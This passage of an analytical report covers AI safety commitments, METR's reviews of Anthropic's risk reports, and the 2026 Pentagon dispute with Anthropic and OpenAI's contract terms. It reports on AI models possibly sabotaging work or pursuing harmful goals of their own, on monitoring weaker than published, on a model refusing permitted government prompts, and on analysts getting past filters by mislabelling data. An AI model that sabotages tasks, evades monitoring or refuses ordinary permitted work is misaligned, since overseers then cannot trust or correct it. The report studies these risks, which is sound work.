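These points add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. The institute probably averages the exact scores and rounds down when it converts them to letters, since it gives 2.66 a C+ even though that is just below 2.7, where a B− begins. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Mistral, in last place, 0.33.

Information sharing makes up a sixth of this score, and leaving it out lowers Anthropic's average from 2.55 to 2.40. The other five areas also depend heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, which can't verify their claims and assumes that official reports are true. For instance, the institute can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it, so the index largely omits the area where companies did worst on the White House commitments.

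xAI's grade fell from D to F in the same edition in which it stopped answering the institute's survey. Its safety work may have got worse, or it may simply have disclosed less. Mistral didn't answer the survey either. It said that the index doesn't suit its approach, which is to release models that anyone can download and modify, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports.

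The index also measures, to a small extent, whether companies agree with the institute's own aims. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company might reasonably reject that policy and still test its products with great care.

### Shorter tests and late reports

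In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities, down from months previously. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testing had taken six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but they don't replace an expert who spends weeks looking for a way around the safeguards. More time doesn't guarantee an answer, since the extra tests of OpenAI's Astra were inconclusive.

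Late safety reports are easier to document because the dates are public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that full documentation would come when the model was generally available. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google maintained that it was honouring them.

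OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and didn't publish a model card until late August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results when the model was released.

The White House commitments required reports on "significant" releases, and Google's and OpenAI's replies both depend on how that word is defined. A company could argue that an experimental model or a modest upgrade doesn't qualify. But thousands of people can use an experimental model as soon as it is public, and it can harm them whatever the company calls the release.

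### An outside check with private access

Outsiders can judge a company better if they can see its unpublished material. METR has reviewed such material from Anthropic several times. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had shared the unredacted version (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report didn't adequately support that claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it issued an updated review to cover the changes.

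In October 2026, METR reviewed the risk that Anthropic's models might act on harmful goals of their own in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. METR's best guess was that "low" was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

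METR described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It based this judgement partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone scoring Anthropic on public documents alone would have missed this, and might have given the company credit for publishing such a long report.

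The review also came late. The August report covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, but METR didn't publish its review until 20 October. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report didn't cover. A careful outside review can therefore improve the next report, but it may come too late to influence the release of the models it examines.

### Is competition the cause?

The Financial Times' account of OpenAI's testing is the most direct evidence that competition weakens compliance. People familiar with the matter told the paper that OpenAI had shortened its testing schedule because of competitive pressure. They were in a position to know, but they were anonymous, and OpenAI's explanation would also account for shorter tests at a company with no rivals.

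Companies' scores on the White House commitments don't support a simple link between competition and broken promises. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, scored higher than any of the other ten companies, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the rest. If competition to build the best model were the main reason companies broke their promises, the companies competing hardest should have scored lowest.

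This doesn't mean that competition made Forum members more careful. They tend to be larger and can afford more safety staff, and most of them signed the pledge earlier. Some of the commitments also fit them better. A company that mainly builds products on other firms' models has little reason to set up a programme for protecting model weights, but it lost points for not describing one.

The pattern across commitments suggests that commercial incentives matter. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Very few described a programme for catching insiders who might steal a model, and such a description would attract few customers and might help a thief. Companies may do what is profitable and neglect the rest even without a close competitor, so the pattern does not necessarily reflect competitive pressure.

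Changes in the grades over time are also hard to interpret. Between the last two editions of the safety index, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+ and Anthropic stayed at C+. These companies were all competing with one another, so competition alone can't explain why some grades fell and others didn't. The later edition also added two indicators, on military use and safety incidents, which may account for some of the changes.

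There is also no record of what companies would have done without the pledges. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results without signing anything, in which case its 83% is little evidence that the pledge changed its behavior. Comparing releases by the same company would provide stronger evidence. For example, if a company planned eight weeks of testing for each of ten models, researchers could check whether it cut the schedule more often when a rival had just launched a competing product. They would also need to know which tests it dropped and whether automated ones had replaced them. Companies have these records but don't routinely publish them.

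## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and the hurried deals of early 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better documented than most decisions at AI companies because both sides filed emails, memoranda and sworn statements in court. OpenAI, which made its own deal with the Pentagon on the night Anthropic's talks collapsed, took no part in the lawsuit, so accounts of its deal rely mostly on its own statements and on anonymous sources.

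### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), the government's name for the Pentagon since September 2025, issued a six-page AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy set the 30-day target for new models, created the Barrier Removal Board and required the "any lawful use" clause.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in the memorandum that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". On this view, a military that fields a model, finds its faults in use and replaces it quickly will overtake one that tests for longer. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He listed security authorisations, contracting, and testing and certification among the obstacles, and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

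Much of the strategy depends on that last claim, but Hegseth did not estimate either risk. The claim is plausible for a tool that drafts routine paperwork, where a two-year delay probably does more harm than some errors. It is harder to accept for battle planning, which the strategy also covers. One of the strategy's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

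The strategy also gave officials personal reasons to hurry. Project leaders had to show progress every month. The Pentagon's AI office would rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact, and future funding would depend mainly on how much people used each system and what it achieved. An official who spent two months negotiating exceptions with a supplier would look slow by these measures.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also aimed to adopt commercial AI quickly. But the new strategy does not mention ethical use. It also leaves in place the department's older preference for human control over weapons without explaining how that fits with "any lawful use", and Defense One warns that commanders could interpret the combination in different ways.

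### Why it refused suppliers' limits

Hegseth's memorandum contains almost no argument for the "any lawful use" clause. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its negotiator with Anthropic, gave one on a podcast in March, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Venezuela in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used its Claude models, whether the operation had involved Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine. Michael took it as a warning that the software might stop working, or refuse an instruction, during the next raid.

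Until recently Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Michael said the Pentagon's leaders were shocked to realise how much they depended on one supplier. He wanted several, all on "the same exact terms", so that the military could switch if one failed. With uniform terms, commanders also wouldn't have to remember which company's model they could use for which task.

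This is a good argument for having more than one supplier, but a weaker one for removing Anthropic's restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputes that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. A new version has to pass security tests and independent evaluations, which Anthropic doesn't run, before anyone uses it in operations. The government also didn't dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to its tools being used in the operation an Anthropic executive had asked about.

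A refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model was a more realistic danger. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military used separate versions called Claude Gov, and could find such refusals in its own tests before an operation.

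In autumn 2025, before both the Venezuela raid and the January memorandum, the Pentagon had told Anthropic to drop its restrictions, so Michael's alarm after the raid can't have started the dispute either. The raid and the memorandum may explain why the Pentagon became less willing to compromise. Once Hegseth had ordered the clause into every AI contract, exempting Anthropic would have required an exception to department policy.

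### From trusted supplier to deadline

Until then the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

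The autumn talks concerned a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December to 4 March, Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language.

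Anthropic could not enforce either restriction with software. It could not directly see how the military used Claude, and the monitoring tool in Claude Gov could neither report to Anthropic nor block anything. The Pentagon was therefore asking to be released from a promise it had made. Such a promise still has some force, because government lawyers can cite it as a reason to say no, and staff can point to it if a superior ignores it.

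Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. It considered Claude too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. This restriction could in principle have been lifted as the technology improved.

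Amodei objected that the law on mass surveillance was out of date. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, but Amodei's point was about data the government can obtain legally. A better reply is that Congress, rather than a supplier's contract, should fix an outdated law. Amodei's restriction required the Pentagon to wait for Congress before using a power it already had, but without the restriction Americans had no such protection until Congress acted.

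The two sides also understood one of Anthropic's offers very differently. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Michael's irritation is still understandable, because a commander under attack would have little use for an exception that requires a phone call to a company.

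By February the argument was public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports citing unnamed people described both sides' positions. In their emails, Amodei and Michael each complained about the "noise".

### The two threats of 24 February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and gave the best account of what he said. She is not neutral, but the government didn't dispute her description in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

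Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers sensitive systems, and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence.

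Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated its product as indispensable. The Pentagon could answer that a supplier is most dangerous when the military can't do without it, as Michael worried after the Venezuela raid, but officials who really feared that Anthropic might sabotage its model would have little reason to force the company to keep supplying it. The threats were consistent as bargaining tactics, though, because they left Anthropic no safe way to refuse.

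The Pentagon's threats also went beyond the usual response to a disagreement with a supplier, which is to buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. But switching would have weakened the military's capabilities. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Claude was far better for warfare than its competitors, which might need months to come close. The Pentagon later dropped its Defense Production Act threat without carrying it out, according to Frenkel, Metz and Barnes's *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with a dozen people.

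On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. He also wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that it was free to choose another contractor. Anthropic was not walking away from the talks, O'Brien (2026) reported, but it rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026). Michael called Amodei a liar on social media that night.

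### The last hours of the talks

The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and OpenAI overlapped on 27 February. The timeline below combines the court's findings and the New York Times account with two reports from the time, Goldman's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026).

| Washington time | Event |
| --- | --- |
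| Morning | President Trump tells Hegseth he has prepared a post ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic |
| 3:47 p.m. | Trump publishes the post while Michael is on a call with Anthropic executives |
| Soon afterwards | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells his staff that a Pentagon deal is emerging |
| About 5 p.m. | Anthropic's deadline passes |
| 5:14 p.m. | Hegseth announces the supply-chain-risk designation |
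| About 10 p.m. | Altman and Michael settle the last details of OpenAI's deal by phone |
| By 10:12 p.m. | Bloomberg reports Altman's announcement of the deal |

In his post, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He published it more than an hour before the deadline, so Anthropic was partly punished while it could still comply. The post may also have made a compromise harder, since any official who then signed a deal would have gone against the president's public order.

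Michael and Anthropic kept talking anyway. People on both sides told Frenkel and colleagues that the two sides were only a few words apart, but those words concerned the most important remaining question, whether the Pentagon could use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, such as location and browsing records. Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on spying for intelligence purposes, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of such data.

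Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was meeting with his executives and needed more time, but the Pentagon did not give him any. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the war.

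### The email of 4 March

Hegseth announced the designation before the Pentagon had produced the paperwork. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk grew during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March.

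That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, and added that he was running out of time.

The district court, which ruled the designation unlawful in August, found this email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk. There are at least two possible explanations. Michael may have seen the designation mainly as leverage, or he may have thought a signed contract would remove much of the risk, since he blamed part of it on Anthropic's terms in his memorandum. The second explanation is more favorable to the Pentagon, but it doesn't explain the fear of sabotage, because a contract would hardly stop a company willing to sabotage a model in wartime.

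On 5 March Michael posted that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic. In an article dated 4 March, The Information had published a leaked memo that Amodei reportedly sent to his staff on 27 February. The memo called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". The leak may have helped end the talks, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. Amodei announced on 5 March that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court.

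Later that month, many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei still thought the two sides had come "within inches" of a deal that should have satisfied everyone, Axios reported. But a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking said there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted any lawful use.

### OpenAI's week

OpenAI had worked with the Pentagon since June 2025, but only on unclassified projects. Altman said the company had turned down classified deals that Anthropic accepted, and that talks about classified work "shifted into high gear" only in the last week of February, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. The New York Times reports that Altman and Michael held a call on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and that the two sides had drafted a rough framework within a day.

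It isn't clear whether the Pentagon or OpenAI contacted the other first. Michael said he contacted OpenAI after realising how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. Altman said Pentagon officials were surprised that OpenAI was willing to consider classified work.

Altman was meanwhile supporting Anthropic's limits in public. On the evening of 26 February, he told his staff in a memo that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and called these "our main red lines" (quoted in Lookdeeper, 2026, *Walking It Back*). By then he had been negotiating with Michael for a day. OpenAI says it did not give up those limits to win the deal. It accepted "all lawful purposes", had the contract cite existing laws and policies, and kept the right to build technical safeguards. Whether this protects as much as Anthropic's proposed restrictions depends on the contract's wording.

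When asked why the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's approach, Altman said that Anthropic seemed to want specific prohibitions rather than references to applicable law, and might have wanted more operational control. But OpenAI also kept considerable technical control. At the staff meeting on 27 February, Altman said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud, where it could update its own filters. On paper, this gave OpenAI more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

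The Pentagon therefore rejected one supplier partly because it feared refusals during an operation, and the same day accepted another that had reserved the right to let its model refuse. Its objection to Anthropic seems to have been less about reliability than about who could set limits in a contract, or perhaps about Anthropic itself. The Intercept (2026) obtained Pentagon papers that complicate this reading, because they call for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this wording came from an early draft and isn't in the final agreement. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft.

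### What Altman admitted, and what changed

Altman quickly conceded mistakes, writing on 28 February that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On 2 March he posted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the result looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (quoted in SFist, 2026).

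The second admission is narrower than many headlines suggested. Altman regretted how quickly OpenAI got the deal out and how it looked, and said such complex issues need clear communication. He didn't say that signing was wrong, and two days earlier he had said that OpenAI thought the offer was good.

The changes to the contract are better evidence that OpenAI had moved too fast. Over the weekend, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told critics that the company couldn't protect against a government agency buying commercial datasets, although she said the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance. The wording OpenAI added on Monday 2 March covered such data. Axios reported that Altman had approached Michael to reopen the terms. Since the two sides could agree on this provision over a weekend, they could presumably have included it from the start.

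The new wording addressed the same issue that had blocked Anthropic's deal three days earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, notes that Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees. The Pentagon may have given OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, but confirming this would require the full text of Anthropic's last proposal. OpenAI's clause rules out "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which may allow more surveillance than the promise Anthropic wanted.

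The public backlash may also have made the Pentagon more flexible. On Friday afternoon it had another supplier ready if Anthropic refused. By Monday it had designated Anthropic a risk, and users and staff were criticizing its deal with the other supplier.

### The $200 million figure

Many reports put the value of OpenAI's February deal at $200 million, a figure that seems to come from an older agreement. SFist (2026), for example, repeated it, citing NPR. In June 2025 the Pentagon had announced a $200 million agreement for OpenAI to develop prototypes, but it committed only $1,999,998 when it made the award. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, showed at the end of March 2026 that the agreement's potential value had since risen by one dollar. Poulson also notes the gap between the roughly $2 million committed and the widely reported figure.

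SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) treats the 2 March amendment as a revision of that older agreement, whereas OpenAI presented the new wording as an addition to its February deal for classified systems. Either way, $200 million is not a reliable price for what OpenAI agreed to in February, and the true value doesn't appear to be public.

Anthropic's $200 million was also a maximum. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of it evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, about 0.6% of the $18 billion it was reportedly on track to earn in 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. The serious financial threat was that companies with military business might stop using Claude.

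### Why OpenAI hurried

Altman says he wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI companies before it did lasting harm. Some of his conduct supports this. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and Altman publicly called the designation "a very bad decision". A deal that satisfied both the Pentagon and a developer with similar limits might have served as a model for Anthropic.

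But OpenAI's offer also made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. When the deadline passed, Michael already had a framework with another supplier, which Frenkel and colleagues call an "ace up his sleeve". Without it, he might have waited for Amodei to come out of his meeting. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that AI companies should have stood together but instead let the administration "play them off against one another". Altman said people would judge OpenAI by whether the deal led to de-escalation. By that test the deal failed, at least at first, because the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic within a week.

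OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act quickly, even if the contract itself was small. A report reposted by LexisNexis explains that classified work could reassure large corporate customers and lead to more government business. OpenAI had recently changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through other cloud providers. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* notes that it had also just announced a partnership with Amazon, whose cloud the government uses. With Anthropic out of favor, OpenAI had a chance to take over a role that only Anthropic had held until recently. OpenAI stood to gain from the deal, but that doesn't show that Altman signed it for that reason.

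The Pentagon's deadline is a fairly weak explanation because it applied to Anthropic, and Altman said officials had made no explicit or implicit threats against OpenAI. The Pentagon also didn't need a replacement that night, since it had given itself six months to phase out Claude. However, OpenAI may have expected better terms while the Pentagon badly wanted an alternative. OpenAI had also just watched the government threaten a competitor, and Altman acknowledged that a future dispute could expose OpenAI to the same designation, so it could feel some pressure even without a threat.

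These motives are compatible, and Altman may have had all of them. Personal relations also mattered. People with knowledge of the talks told the New York Times that Michael preferred Altman to Amodei. Almost everyone involved other than Hegseth and Amodei told Axios that Claude would have been the military's default AI without those two men. If they are right, less hostile negotiators might have reached a deal under the same policy and deadline, and the case is weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would treat another developer.

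The public record doesn't show whether the Pentagon would have accepted OpenAI's terms from Anthropic, whether Trump would have held back his post if Anthropic had agreed by lunchtime, or what Altman knew about the state of Anthropic's talks when he negotiated his own deal. Altman's messages with Michael between 25 and 27 February might answer the last question, but the emails the court describes are between Michael and Amodei.

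## What the military contracts allow and forbid

Nobody outside the companies and the government can read these contracts in full. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its February agreement. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The pages come mostly from the prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A definition or exception elsewhere in a contract could change the meaning of any published clause, so even an expert's reading is provisional.

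### Anthropic's two bans

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, whether or not the law allowed them.

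The ban on autonomous warfare still allowed work on targeting, because Anthropic objected to removing people from the decision but not to helping them make it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through a Palantir system.

The court called the policy a "purely contractual limit", with no software to enforce it. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* describes filters in Claude Gov that could refuse requests, but the court's undisputed findings contradict this.

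| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's terms, 28 February | OpenAI's terms after 2 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted uses | Whatever the policy doesn't ban | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Also no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
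| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | No change |
| Control of the running model | Anthropic has none | OpenAI runs the model's safeguards in the cloud | No change |
| Supplier's view of use | None directly | OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff | No change |

### What OpenAI's phrases do

OpenAI's agreement begins with a broad permission, and most of its limits refer to rules that already bind the Pentagon.

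The weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this clause doesn't either. The main rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 from January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* explains that the directive doesn't require a person to approve each use of force and doesn't define "appropriate". In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.

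The clause therefore mostly commits the Pentagon to following its own policy, which has some value because breaking the policy would also break the contract. The same sentence covers other high-stakes decisions, but only those that existing rules already reserve for a human. OpenAI's public red line on automated decisions, which mentions systems like "social credit", has no such condition.

The February text bars "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information. A programme with a stated purpose, a supervisor's approval and a limit on how long it keeps data has constraints, even if it covers millions of people. EFF, a digital rights group, asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reports that the words "private information" didn't stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers.

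OpenAI read its own contract more strictly. It said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract explicitly said this wasn't a lawful use. But in the published February text, the sentence on unconstrained monitoring comes closest to saying this.

The March addition is a clear improvement. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", so purchased data is no longer automatically exempt.

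Most of the remaining argument is about the word "intentionally". According to EFF, the government has long said that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally, while watching people abroad. Tillipman, who runs the procurement law programme at George Washington University, warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" without a definition of surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

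The ban also opens with "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman says this could reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. She leans towards the narrower reading because the rest of the published text leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. The sentence on purchased data has a similar weakness because it states what "the Department understands" instead of prohibiting the conduct. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon would struggle to disown an understanding it had put in writing.

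OpenAI says its contract bars intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using its tools, but it hasn't published that provision. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he didn't believe the contract contained the provision, because such a provision would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Carson helps run a political group that Anthropic has funded, so he isn't a neutral observer.

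### Purchased location data

Suppose a military unit buys a year of phone location records and asks the model to list everyone who attended a protest outside an army base, along with where they live.

Under the February text, OpenAI would have had a case against this use, but it would have been hard to make. The unit could argue that records anyone can buy aren't "private information" and that a search about one event isn't "unconstrained". Intelligence activities involving private information must also follow directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and a protest by Americans would hardly provide one. But the unit might reply that it was protecting a base, not gathering intelligence.

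The amended text is much clearer, and it is hard to find a sensible reading of it that allows what the unit is doing, which is deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data.

If the unit looked for spies by searching the same records for phones that had visited a foreign military site, the model would have to process the movements of millions of Americans to find a few suspects. The Pentagon could say that it was looking for foreign agents and that everyone else's data was incidental. The amended text might well allow the search.

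Anthropic's proposed wording would probably have forbidden both searches. According to Amodei's leaked memo, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". A ban on analysing a type of data applies whatever the analyst intends, so it is harder to evade. But it would also block a genuine search for spies, which is a fair reason for the Pentagon to resist it.

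### A drone that takes targets from a server

Suppose a drone streams video to a server, where an OpenAI model picks out a vehicle and sends back its coordinates. The drone then fires without anyone approving the strike.

OpenAI says its cloud-only rule prevents fully autonomous weapons because they would require "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the device itself. But The Decoder points out that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a server, which would satisfy the rule without putting a human in control.

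The rule still has practical value. A drone that depends on a server for targeting can't target when it loses the connection. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) also notes that cloud systems are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong.

Whether the contract forbids the strike depends on the directive. If a commander approved the area, the hours and the type of vehicle before launch, the Pentagon could consider that an appropriate level of human judgment and argue that the strike complies. If nobody exercised any real judgment, the strike would violate the directive and probably the contract. The March addition doesn't apply because it covers only surveillance.

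Anthropic's ban, in its ordinary meaning, would cover the strike because no person chose the target, even if a commander had approved the general mission. But Anthropic would have had no direct way of finding out. If an officer reviewed and approved each target, both companies' terms would probably allow the strike.

OpenAI is already involved in work near this boundary. One team's entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms uses its models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. The speaker chooses the target if the command is specific, but a vague command may leave more of that choice to the rest of the system.

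### Which company's terms protect better

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier deal for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It argues that other developers relied on usage policies, while it keeps control of its "safety stack", the protections built into and around the model. It says it can update its filters, check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and involve security-cleared engineers and safety researchers.

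The court's findings support part of this comparison. Anthropic had a broader promise but could not detect violations of it, whereas a filter can stop a request before it causes harm. Tillipman criticizes the deal but thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection on paper.

In his memo, Amodei called such approaches "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model can't determine whether a person will review its answer, whether the records it is reading concern Americans, or whether the people in them consented. Users can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data. In the protest example, an analyst could remove the place names and label the phones as foreign, and a filter might then classify the request as routine intelligence work.

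The percentages are a guess by the head of a rival company that had just lost the business. The problem is real, but it affects Anthropic's approach too, because a written ban doesn't stop an analyst from mislabelling data either. A ban does make the conduct a clearer breach if someone discovers it. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice what a filter misses, but the published terms don't specify how much of the work they can see or what they may do about it.

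A contract could both include Anthropic's explicit bans and let the supplier run filters, which would give the supplier a clear rule and some way to detect violations.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Tillipman points out that if OpenAI's safety stack blocks something the law permits, it isn't clear under the agreement whether the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses or OpenAI's control of its filters prevails. OpenAI says it has "full discretion", but hasn't published the clause that grants it. Tillipman thinks the January strategy's call for models without usage policy constraints could reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

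OpenAI announced the deal before the details were settled. Days later, Connie LaRossa, the company's national security policy lead, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder reports that the two sides had three months to work out technical mechanisms and specific uses.

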